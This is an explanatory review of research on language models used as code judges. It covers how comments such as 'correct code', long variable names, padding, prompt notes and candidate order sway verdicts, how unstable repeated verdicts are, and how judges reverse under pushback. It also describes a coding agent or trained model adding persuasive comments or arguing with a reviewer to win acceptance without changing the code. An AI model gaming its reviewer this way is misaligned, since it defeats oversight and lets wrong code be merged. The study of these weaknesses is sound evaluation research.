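# How language models misjudge code: persuasive presentation, unstable verdicts and credit for plausible but wrong solutions

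## How language models grade code, and how their errors are measured

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score, accept, reject or rank a piece of work. In software, that work is mostly code, often written by another language model. The judge is used in place of a programmer who reads the code or a test suite that runs it. Programmers are slow and expensive. Tests cost little to run, but somebody has to write them, and they check only what their writer thought of.

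Language models have only recently been used as judges in software engineering. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, searched the literature up to August 2025 and found 42 studies that used them this way: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first eight months of 2025. In 27 of these studies, the judge assessed generated code. Its verdict can change because of a comment that doesn't affect how the code runs, or between two runs on identical text, and a verdict that stays the same every time can still be wrong.

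### What a judge reads and what it returns

For example, a task description might require a function that moves money between two accounts, rejects any transfer that would overdraw the source account, and changes either both balances or neither.

```python
def transfer(accounts, source, target, amount):
    if accounts[source] < amount:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    accounts[source] -= amount
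    accounts[target] += amount
```

This is a candidate solution, meaning the code being judged and any comments or explanation submitted with it. It reads well but is wrong. If `target` is missing from `accounts`, the fourth line takes the money out of the source account and the fifth line stops with an error, so the money is lost.

A judge needs at least the task and the candidate solution. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, gave their judges a description, the function's signature and the code. One of their prompts asked for a 0 (wrong) or a 1 (correct) with a rationale. They deliberately left out a reference solution because code reviewers don't have one in practice. Other designs add a reference solution, test output, or a rubric, which is a checklist of what a correct solution should do. Raghavendra,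 Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had a model explore the code repository and write the rubric, then scored each proposed change against it. The judge returns a label, a score or a ranking, and optionally an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

In pointwise judging, the model evaluates one candidate alone, while in pairwise judging it compares two and picks the better one. CodeJudgeBench uses the pairwise format, and *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes it as pairs of answers already verified as good and bad. A pairwise verdict doesn't establish that the preferred candidate is correct. A judge might rightly prefer `transfer` to a version without the overdraft check, even though `transfer` loses money. Guessing also gets half of all pairs right, so a pairwise accuracy of 60% is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

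Judges also differ in whether they can run code. A judge that can only read must work out from the text that the error occurs after the withdrawal, while one with tools can call the function with a missing account and check the balances. In an experiment by Findeis and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, a code execution tool raised a judge's agreement with the true answers from below 42% to about 72% on pairs of right and wrong Python solutions. However, execution requires a working environment for every repository, and Raghavendra and colleagues gave this overhead as their reason for doing without it. Running `transfer` also reveals the defect only if the judge happens to try a missing account.

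### Where the verdicts go

Selecting among samples is the least demanding use of a judge. A system generates many attempts at one problem and keeps the one with the highest score, so the judge can be consistently too harsh or too lenient as long as it ranks a correct attempt first. Raghavendra and colleagues selected this way on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source Python projects. With attempts from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, they reached 54.2%, at least 3.5 percentage points above the strongest alternative they compared. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same mechanism for benchmarking, where the score is itself the result and must therefore be comparable across tasks and models.

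Training requires still more of a scorer than selection does. In reinforcement learning the score becomes a reward, and the training procedure pushes the model towards whatever scores well. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) showed that scorers that are similarly useful for selection can have very different effects in training. It studied models trained specifically for scoring, rather than general models prompted to judge. Such a scorer reads the full record of an attempt and outputs YES or NO. The score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Two early scorers improved selection by nearly the same amount, 4.7% and 4.5%, but when they were used as rewards, one produced smooth improvement and the other made training collapse.

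The scorer that failed was worse at separating correct from incorrect attempts over the whole range. Its AUC, the chance that a random correct attempt outscores a random incorrect one, was lower by 0.095. It was also about three times worse calibrated. When a scorer is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. Success at picking the best attempt is therefore weak evidence that a judge is fit to train on.

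*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a smaller role. Tests still decide whether an attempt passes or fails. The model then compares pairs of its own attempts that had the same test result, and its preferences are converted into a small, bounded bonus that cannot lift a failing attempt above a passing one.

Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, describe software teams that use one model to write code and a second to review it and decide whether it is correct enough to merge. They worry that when the second model has no basis for a decision, it still returns a confident verdict with reasons, and the person relying on it can't tell it from a well-founded one. Grading student programs works the same way, with the marking scheme as the rubric, and a mistake there can lose a student marks.

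### Tests as reference labels

Running tests is not always enough to grade code. Tests are sometimes hard to write, and He and colleagues give web scraping and the training of AI models as examples. Where tests exist, they may miss cases. Suppose `transfer` comes with two tests, one for an ordinary payment and one for an attempted overdraft. It passes both, but other cases remain untested.

Studies of judges mostly use tests to set the reference label, the verdict that counts as correct. A faulty test can therefore make a judge's correct verdict look like a mistake, or hide a real mistake.

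Some tests are too weak to reject wrong code. Before using CoderEval, a benchmark of 460 Java and Python problems, Crupi and colleagues checked whether its tests rejected functions that did nothing useful. A function with an empty body passed the tests for nine Java problems, and a function with a single line such as `return null` passed for 17 more Java problems and one Python problem. The benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests for another 59 problems. They excluded all 86 problems.

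Other tests are too strict. In SWE-bench Verified, a change counts as correct only if it passes both the tests that failed before the fix and the regression tests that should pass throughout. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails.

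OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a pipeline of AI agents, with a human making the final decision, marked 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, while a separate panel of engineers marked 249. Some tests could reject code that followed the instructions. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two. Other tests checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent pipeline.

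Maintainers may also reject code that passes the tests. The main evidence is *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects that SWE-bench Verified draws on, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). They were not told whether a person or a model had written them. The pull requests came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers would have refused about half of those that passed the tests.

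"About half" is an adjusted figure. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted approval rate is on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. The unadjusted gap is 34.9 points, and the maintainers rejected between half and two thirds of the changes that passed the tests.

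None of these numbers measures the share of passing changes that contain bugs. Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The conditions were also artificial. Agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. Human labels can also be inconsistent, since only 68% of patches that had already been merged were approved when a single reviewer looked at each one again.

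METR also looked for good changes that the tests had wrongly failed, and found them on only one of 27 issues. That is far below the 59.4% from the SWE-bench Verified audit, probably mostly because the samples differed. The audit covered 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, where over-strict tests are more common, and 59.4% of those is about 16% of the full 500. METR used a small set of patches that it had not picked at random.

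### False acceptance, false rejection and kappa

A judge's verdict can differ from a study's reference label in two ways. The judge makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong solution, and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. Here are 100 invented verdicts.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by the reference label | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong by the reference label | 12 | 8 | 20 |
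| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The judge rejects 8 of the 80 correct solutions, a false rejection rate of 10%, and accepts 12 of the 20 incorrect ones, a false acceptance rate of 60%. It agrees with the reference label on 80 of the 100 solutions, but a judge that accepted every solution would also agree on 80.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if judge and label kept their overall proportions but had nothing to do with each other:

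$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o = 0.80$. The judge accepts 84% of solutions and 80% are correct, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.84 \times 0.80 + 0.16 \times 0.20 = 0.704$, and $\kappa = 0.096 / 0.296 \approx 0.32$, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1 and the judge that accepts everything gets 0.

Kappa is hard to compare across studies because it depends on the mix of correct and wrong solutions. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, grades a batch of 20 correct and 80 wrong solutions, kappa falls to about 0.16. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong changes even more, from 12 of 84 in the first batch to 48 of 66 in the second. The two error rates carry over better from one benchmark to another, though they too depend on how subtle the wrong solutions are.

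Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong code, which risks bad merges, or reject correct code, which wastes work. The best of the eight judges that Crupi and colleagues tested was GPT-4-turbo, a model now several generations old. Its kappa against the test results was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It was lenient on Java, accepting 50% of the wrong functions and rejecting 28% of the correct ones. On Python it was harsh, accepting 35% of the wrong functions and rejecting 54% of the correct ones.

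Not every recorded error is the judge's fault. Crupi and colleagues read a sample of false acceptances by all eight models and attributed 37% to faulty behaviour that the judge had missed, 32% to the judge not knowing which other parts of the codebase a solution had to use, and 27% to ambiguous task descriptions. In a separate paper, He and colleagues raise a more basic objection to agreement coefficients, which were designed for interchangeable human raters who make random errors. They argue that a model's errors are consistent and reproducible, and that these coefficients detect such errors poorly.

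### One function, three failures

Suppose a judge correctly rejects `transfer`. Someone then adds the comment "atomic: both balances change or neither does" above the last two lines, and the judge accepts the function. Python ignores comments, so the function still loses money in the same circumstances. This is presentation bias, a change of verdict caused by a feature that does not alter what the code does. A researcher can detect it without a reference label by comparing the verdicts on two versions that behave identically.

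A verdict flip occurs when the same judge, given the same text and prompt twice, accepts once and rejects once. Again, no label is necessary, because one of the two answers must be wrong. If the provider changes the underlying model or someone edits the prompt between the two runs, the difference may come from judge replacement, and it is weak evidence of how steady either judge is.

Random flips in a judge's verdicts can be mistaken for presentation bias. If a judge ignores comments and accepts `transfer` at random half the time, one run with the comment and one without will give different verdicts in half of all trials. An experiment on comments therefore needs repeated runs of both versions to show that the comment caused a difference.

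A judge may also accept `transfer` on every run, with or without the comment. Neither of the previous checks would detect this error. Only comparison with a reference label reveals the false acceptance, and the label has to come from a test that tries a missing account, which the two tests above do not. Taking the majority of ten runs would reduce the flips of an unsteady judge, but here it returns the same wrong answer with ten times the computation.

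## Experiments that change comments, names and explanations but not behaviour

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) reports the main experiment on presentation bias in code.

### Six edits to contest programs

Moon and colleagues used 2,000 programs submitted to beginner-level programming contests. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they chose 200 problems and randomly drew one correct and one incorrect submission per problem. The incorrect programs ran but printed a wrong answer, so a judge could not catch them by spotting a syntax error. The researchers deleted the contestants' comments, which might already have influenced a judge, and then applied six edits, one at a time.

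| Edit | What the researchers did | Usual effect | Average shift in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of correctness | Put the comment "correct code" at the top | More acceptances | 16.2 |
| Expert author | Put a comment at the top that credits an expert and promises a right answer | Slightly more acceptances from some judges | 1.7 |
| Novice author | Put a comment at the top that names a beginner and warns of errors | More rejections | 5.6 |
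| Misleading description | Added two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does | More rejections | 15.3 |
| Renamed variables | Replaced variable names with 24 random letters | More acceptances | 4.3 |
| Unused code | Added one function that the program never calls | No clear direction | 3.1 |

The last column gives the average size of the shift, regardless of direction, across six judges, five languages, and both correct and incorrect programs. The 16.2 and the 1.7 come from applying the paper's formula to its full results.

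The six judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All are several generations old. The paper cites Gemini 2.0 Flash as a 2025 model, and the others date from 2024. Each judge read the problem and the program, wrote out its reasoning, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. The commercial models' answers still varied a little, so the researchers averaged three runs of each.

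Random verdict flips are therefore unlikely to explain the large shifts. The small shifts need more caution, because each accuracy figure is based on about 200 programs and a one-point shift amounts to about two of them. The claim of correctness moved verdicts in the same direction for all six judges in all five languages, on both correct and incorrect programs. The expert comment produced no such consistent pattern.

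### What two words do to the acceptance rate

Without any comment, GPT-4o accepted 84.7% of the correct Python programs and 36.9% of the incorrect ones. With a "correct code" comment at the top, it accepted 92.2% and 49.0%. In an even mix of correct and incorrect programs, the comment raises the share that GPT-4o accepts from 60.8% to 70.6%, but overall accuracy falls only from 73.9% to 71.6%, and Cohen's kappa from 0.48 to 0.43.

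The misleading descriptions had the opposite effect on GPT-4o, which accepted only 39.0% of the programs with those comments. It accepted 1.8 times as many with the other kind. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, because both kinds of comment lowered it slightly, to almost the same level (71.5% with the misleading descriptions).

The other judges shifted in the same directions. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct Python programs that the judge accepts, followed by the percentage of incorrect ones it accepts.

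| Judge | No comment | "Correct code" | Misleading description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 / 36.9 | 92.2 / 49.0 | 60.5 / 17.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.2 / 7.3 | 53.7 / 14.8 | 17.2 / 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 / 36.5 | 88.1 / 48.2 | 68.8 / 23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 / 19.3 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 48.7 / 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 / 16.5 | 83.3 / 41.9 | 24.5 / 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 / 5.3 | 46.4 / 28.2 | 2.0 / 1.0 |

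The comment claiming that the code is correct raises overall accuracy for four of the six judges when half the programs are correct and half are incorrect. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, goes from 66.3% to 70.7%. Without the comment, these four judges rejected more than a third of the correct programs. The comment makes them more lenient, and they accept more additional correct programs than additional incorrect ones. It carries no information about correctness, because the researchers added it to correct and incorrect programs alike. Accuracy rises only because these judges were so harsh to begin with, and a study that reported only accuracy would make the comment look like an improvement.

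The comment does more damage when only some programs contain it. When all of them do, the judge becomes more lenient overall but still favours correct programs, whereas uneven use can lead it to accept incorrect programs more often than correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B accepts 28.2% of incorrect programs with the comment and only 12.0% of correct programs without it. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures are 41.9% and 49.0%, so it loses most of its ability to tell them apart. GPT-4o distinguishes them better, at 49.0% and 84.7%.

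Training on code didn't protect a judge either. In a smaller test on Python, Moon and colleagues tried two sizes of Code Llama, a code-specialised model family from 2023. When a comment claimed the code was correct, the 34B version accepted every correct program and about 98% of the incorrect ones. It was already a poor judge without the comment, accepting 79% of the incorrect programs.

### Authors, descriptions, names and unused code

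The weak effect of the expert comment is surprising, because it includes the same claim as the two-word comment and adds to it. One of its ten versions says that an expert wrote the code and "guarantees a correct solution". It is unclear why the plain label "correct code" works so much better. The expert comment also serves as a rough control. It shows that an extra line of text has little effect on these judges by itself, so the wording of "correct code" is responsible for most of its effect.

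The novice comment lowered acceptance in 95% of the comparisons. All ten versions of the comment combine a statement about the author with a warning about the code, such as "might not work as intended", so the experiment cannot separate their effects on the judge.

To create the misleading descriptions, Moon and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, write comments that were wrong about the code but used words from the problem. Three of the researchers then checked that the code still worked as before. In the example they print, the judge repeated the false description in its reasoning and rejected a correct program because of it. They had asked the judge only whether the code implemented the task.

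Moon and colleagues also conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Misleading descriptions changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and Llama 3.1 8B's by only 11.7. But Llama accepted just 12.0% of correct Python programs before the edit, so its acceptance rate for them could not fall by more than 12 points. GPT-4o was more robust when measured by the share of these acceptances that each model kept after the edit. It kept more than two thirds, while Llama lost most of its own as its rate fell to 2.0%.

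Random 24-letter variable names raised acceptance in 80% of the comparisons, even though they should make a program harder to follow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 8 to 13 percentage points more of the incorrect programs. In a test of different name lengths with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, random one-letter names made the model harsher, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient. The leniency grew with length up to 48 letters, the longest length tested.

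Moon and colleagues suggest that judges take long names for a sign of sophistication. Alternatively, a judge may lose track of the logic, find fewer faults, real or imagined, and accept the program by default. Their printed examples give some support to the second explanation, because the judge's reasoning went wrong after renaming, whereas after a claim of correctness or expertise it reasoned soundly about an incorrect program and still accepted it. Neither explanation accounts for the results for one-letter names.

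Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding several did. Eight made the correct Python programs about six times as long, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of those programs rose from 79.7% to 89.3%. Its acceptance of incorrect programs rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. The researchers point out that they cannot separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity. The distinction may hardly matter for a system that generates code, since it can easily add such padding.

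A judge's written explanation is of limited use for detecting these shifts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges often changed their verdicts in response to cues about a text's source, its date or its author's social group without mentioning the cue. Its tasks were everyday explanations and creative writing, so the result isn't directly about code, but it is consistent with the cases in which a judge analysed a wrong program soundly and still accepted it. Moon and colleagues tried one remedy, having the judge write test cases first, and it reduced the shifts only modestly.

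### Notes about a candidate in the judge's prompt

The experiments described so far edited the code itself. *Bias in the Loop* changed the prompt instead and left the candidate solutions as they were. Its judges wrote their own solution, then compared two candidates, A and B. The researchers tested twelve influences, which were the order of the candidates and eleven short notes, used one per trial, that described A and usually B as well.

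In some notes, the researchers wrote that A came from a well-known model or from the judge's own model family, or that A was a refined revision and B the unrefined draft. In others, they mentioned popularity with developers, agreement with an expert handbook, visible reasoning steps, length, formatting or tone. They attached each note to whichever candidate came first, without checking whether it was true, and ran every pair in both orders so that the note favoured the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other.

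The experiment used the 5,352 pairs of *CodeJudgeBench*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), which cover writing a solution, repairing a faulty one, and writing a unit test. Two of the judges were small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The table shows their results for writing solutions, with three of the eleven notes. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

| Judge and note about the first candidate | Accuracy, right answer first (%) | Accuracy, right answer second (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Picks the first candidate (%) |
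|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no note | 67.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, confident tone | 76.4 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, refined revision | 76.7 | 65.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, longer and more detailed | 57.6 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no note | 61.0 | 44.3 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, confident tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 50.5 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 51.9 | 85.1 |
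| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, longer and more detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 29.1 |

The swings for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B are large, but this judge was close to guessing even without a note, with an average accuracy of 52.6%. When the note praised the tone of the first candidate, the judge picked that candidate 92% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Qwen3-4B could do the task to some extent, and its results resemble those for the claim of correctness. A note shifted its preference by 7 to 10 points but left its average accuracy about the same.

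The note about length worked against the candidate it described, but Moon and colleagues found that judges accepted code more often when unused functions made it longer. The two results are compatible, since a judge may distrust a response that someone calls lengthy and still give credit for length that nobody points out. Testing how a judge reacts to a description of a feature therefore cannot replace testing the feature itself.

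The "refined revision" note affected Qwen3-4B much more on hard pairs than on easy ones. When the right answer came first, the note raised accuracy from 94.4% to 97.6% on easy repair pairs and from 43.0% to 61.6% on hard ones. When the same note favoured the wrong answer, accuracy on hard pairs fell from 54.5% to 36.7%. The difference is partly due to the labels, since CodeJudgeBench calls a pair hard when few strong judges get it right. A note has more influence when the code itself gives a judge little evidence about which answer is right. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was uncertain on both easy and hard pairs, and notes affected it about as much on each.

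The same pattern appears across the three tasks. Notes did the most damage on unit tests, where the judge sees only the problem and two pairs of inputs and expected outputs, with no code or error message. When the right answer came first, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy on that task ranged from 25.4% to 88.1%, depending on the note.

*Bias in the Loop* also measured the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B assigned to each answer in two pairs. On the hard pair, with the right answer first, a note about its confident tone raised the probability of the right answer from 0.012 to 0.707 and reversed the verdict. On the easy pair, with the right answer second, a note in favour of the wrong one lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.977 to 0.594, but the verdict stayed the same. Two pairs are little evidence, but the easy one illustrates how a count of changed verdicts can miss cases where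 the verdict nearly changed.

Qwen3-4B returned a usable verdict on only 44% of the pairs. On the rest, it often kept writing until it ran out of space. The accuracy figures cover only the pairs it answered, and those pairs may differ from one note to the next.

The other problem concerns the third judge, a GPT model whose version the paper doesn't specify. To save money, the researchers report its results only with the right answer first, so a gain in accuracy could simply be a stronger preference for the first candidate. Also, under all eleven notes and on all three tasks, GPT's overall accuracy changes by exactly as much as Qwen3-4B's, to the hundredth of a percentage point. With the note about a well-known model, for instance, GPT falls from 77.46% to 62.51% on unit tests and Qwen3-4B from 58.43% to 43.48%, a drop of 14.95 points in both cases. Separate runs of two different models would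 not agree this closely in all 33 cases. *Bias in the Loop* uses the GPT results to argue that widely used commercial judges share the weakness, but the results cannot support that claim until someone explains the match.

Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence on how the order of candidates affects stronger models. They tested 26 judges on every pair in both orders, with no notes, and found that accuracy differed by up to 14 points between the orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B, a model trained for judging, tended to favour the second candidate on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the right answer first when it judged new solutions, and with the right answer second when it judged repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, was also the least sensitive to order.

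### Prose as evidence

Removing every comment and explanation before judging slightly lowered average accuracy in a test by Jiang and colleagues. They gave 12 judges the same pairs of solutions in three forms. Average accuracy was 71.4% with the model's full response, including its explanation, 70.3% with the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the code alone.

The effect varied by judge. The two most accurate judges did not benefit from the full response. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most accurate with code and comments (82.0%) and least accurate with the full response (80.6%), while Claude 4 Sonnet did best with bare code (79.3%). RM-R1-32B gained the most, rising from 62.5% with bare code to 67.2% with the full response. The effect also depended on which model wrote the solutions. For solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy was 60.8% with bare code, 62.1% with comments and 65.4% with the full response.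 Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually returned code without an explanation, and removing the comments from its solutions made almost no difference.

Jiang and colleagues and Moon and colleagues do not contradict each other, because the prose in their experiments has a different relation to the code. Whether a comment $c$ is evidence depends on how much more often it accompanies correct code than wrong code:

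$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid c)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid c)} = \frac{P(c\mid \text{correct})}{P(c\mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

Moon and colleagues added the comment "correct code" to every program, so the first fraction on the right is exactly 1, and a judge that reacts to the comment is making a mistake. In CodeJudgeBench, the model that wrote the code also wrote the prose. Its explanation may describe the algorithm accurately, mention an unresolved case, or show that the model misread the problem, and any of these can legitimately change a verdict. If the comment in `transfer` had been "assumes both accounts exist", it would have led the judge to the defect.

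A comment can also lose its value as evidence. If programmers rarely write "handles missing accounts" unless their code does so, a judge is right to give the comment some weight. But if a model learns in training that such comments earn higher scores, it will start to add them to all its code, and they will be as common in code that doesn't handle missing accounts as in code that does. A judge that gives reasonable weight to human programmers' comments could therefore be wrong to give the same weight to comments by a model trained against it.

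Neither experiment separates the effect of evidence from the effect of persuasion. Jiang and colleagues removed all the prose, and with it both evidence and persuasion, so their small average gain could be a large benefit from removing persuasion minus a large harm from losing evidence. Moon and colleagues added an empty claim, which measures persuasion but not what honest explanations contribute.

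A better comparison would keep each program fixed and vary only the explanation. The judge would see the program with no explanation, with its author's explanation, with an equally long and confident one that contains nothing specific, and with one borrowed from another attempt at the same problem. The researchers would report acceptance rates separately for correct and incorrect programs.

An empty explanation is needed as a control because a judge that has only become more lenient can seem to understand the code better. Without a comment, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 49.0% of correct and 16.5% of incorrect Python programs, a gap of 32.5 points. Adding the words "correct code" widened the gap to 41.4 points, although they contain no information about any particular program. A real explanation should therefore count as evidence only if it helps the judge more than an empty one does.

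Pairing a program with another solution's explanation would be the most revealing experiment, especially when the program is wrong and the explanation was written for a correct one. The explanation then describes behaviour that the task requires and the program lacks. A judge that relies on the explanation instead of the code will accept the program, while one that compares the two is more likely to find the fault. The CodeJudgeBench pairs already contain the material for this test, at least where both responses include an explanation.

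### Newer judges

The judges in Moon and colleagues' experiment were not strong even by 2025 standards. Two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 59.1% and 54.8% on CodeJudgeBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 82.1%. Since notes have the most influence when a judge is unsure, they should sway better judges less on the same beginner-level programs, but may sway them just as much on programs that are difficult for them.

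*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests with cues of this kind on judges that included five language models from 2026. It used a neutral note as a baseline to control for the effect of adding any text. Compared with that baseline, the odds that a verdict would flip were 18.3 times as high with a cue about tone, 4.7 times as high with a majority opinion or a change of order, and 3.1 times as high with an appeal to authority. Tone was also the strongest cue for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. These figures cover all the paper's material, most of which is not code.

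Among the preference items, where the judge picks the better of two responses, pairs of programs were the least affected, with odds of a flip 0.40 times those of the reference group. This is mildly encouraging for code, but each pair matched tested code with code written by open models, and the difference in quality may have been easy to see. Subtle faults would be a harder test. Faros, a company that uses a model to score code, also tried to raise the scores by adding comments and did not succeed.

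### Authors who argue with the judge

A coding agent can use comments to persuade a reviewer before the verdict. If the reviewer rejects the code, the agent can also reply, which gives it another chance to change the outcome without changing the code.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) repeated judges' original evaluations to measure random flips, asked again in neutral words to measure the effect of another turn of conversation, and then challenged the verdicts. The verdicts were highly stable under the first two treatments, but the judges often reversed them when challenged. Neither the judges' stated confidence nor their reasons for the new verdicts identified which judgments were likely to be reversed. Consistency over repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that a judge will keep its verdict when someone argues against it.

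Some of this may be a general tendency to reverse a verdict when challenged, whichever side the challenger takes. The paper separately tested challenges in both directions to distinguish such reversals from successful steering towards a chosen answer. The distinction matters for code review because an agent whose patch has been rejected needs only a reversal to get it accepted.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine judges on 14 tasks at several levels of pressure and reported that 25% to 71% of verdicts flipped under pushback. Its discussion centres on safety tasks, and its example is an appeal against a moderation decision, so the range should not be read as a flip rate for code. A flip can also be correct, as when a judge has wrongly rejected a patch and changes its verdict after the author points to the line that handles the disputed case. The paper therefore distinguishes changes that correct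 a verdict from changes that corrupt one. None of the nine judges was consistently robust or consistently corrective under pressure.

It also notes that most judges today give a single verdict and probably never face a reply. This may change sooner in software than elsewhere, because teams already pair a model that writes code with one that reviews it.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used a design for legal cases that would carry over to code. Models acting as advocates wrote arguments for a party, and 20 judge models or configurations read exactly the same arguments, so differences in their verdicts could not come from differences in what they read. The design would suit code better than legal disputes, because tests can supply a reference label. An advocate could argue for both correct and incorrect patches, and researchers could separately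 count how often it overturned right and wrong verdicts.

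## Repeated grading of the same code

Most evaluations grade each solution once. One verdict is enough only if a second run with the same code, prompt and model would rarely return a different one.

### Why identical requests get different verdicts

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. At higher temperature settings, the software more often draws a token other than the most probable one. Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, so a different draw near the start can lead to different reasoning. On `transfer`, the explanation in one run might begin with the overdraft check and end in approval. In another run, it might begin with the two balance updates, point out that the second can fail, and lead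 to a rejection.

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gives three likely reasons, all taken from earlier work on cloud services. The first is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can slightly change the total. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The second is that some models send each token through only a few of their internal components, and the choice of components can depend on the other requests in the batch. The third is that the provider may run the same model on different generations of hardware.

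These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but once one token changes, everything the model writes afterwards builds on it. Ayyagari measured how often verdicts changed but did not isolate the causes, so all three remain hypotheses. The measured rates may also be too low, because the provider may have returned stored answers to some repeated requests.

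A judge that plans and calls tools has more points at which two runs can diverge. It decides which files to read, which tests to run and what the output means, and each decision affects the next. If each of 20 steps had a 3% chance of going differently on a second run, the two runs would diverge somewhere 46% of the time. Many of these differences would not affect the verdict. Tools can also give two runs the same result after they diverge, since calling `transfer` with a missing account produces the same error whatever led the judge to try it. Whether tools make a judge more or less consistent therefore has to be measured.

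### Repeated runs on code

Besides its experiment with notes about the candidates, *Bias in the Loop* tested whether its three judges gave the same verdict when they repeated a comparison. Each judge compared every pair of candidates twice, in a fresh conversation each time, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. The table gives the percentage of pairs that got the same verdict both times when the prompt contained no note.

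| Judge | Writing a solution | Repairing a solution | Writing a unit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.6 | 91.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 58.6 | 65.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT (unspecified version) | 85.1 | 92.6 | 69.9 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's repeated verdicts on unit tests agreed no more often than two coin tosses would, which is half the time. Qwen3-4B was much steadier, though its agreement on unit tests fell from 86.2% for easy pairs to 58.6% for hard ones. It often failed to return a verdict, so its figures presumably cover only the pairs it answered both times.

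The GPT row deserves little weight. All 36 of GPT's overall agreement rates, which cover the three tasks with no note and with each of the eleven notes, are within 2.5 points of the corresponding rates for Qwen3-4B. This closeness is unexplained, as are the identical shifts in accuracy that the notes caused in these two judges.

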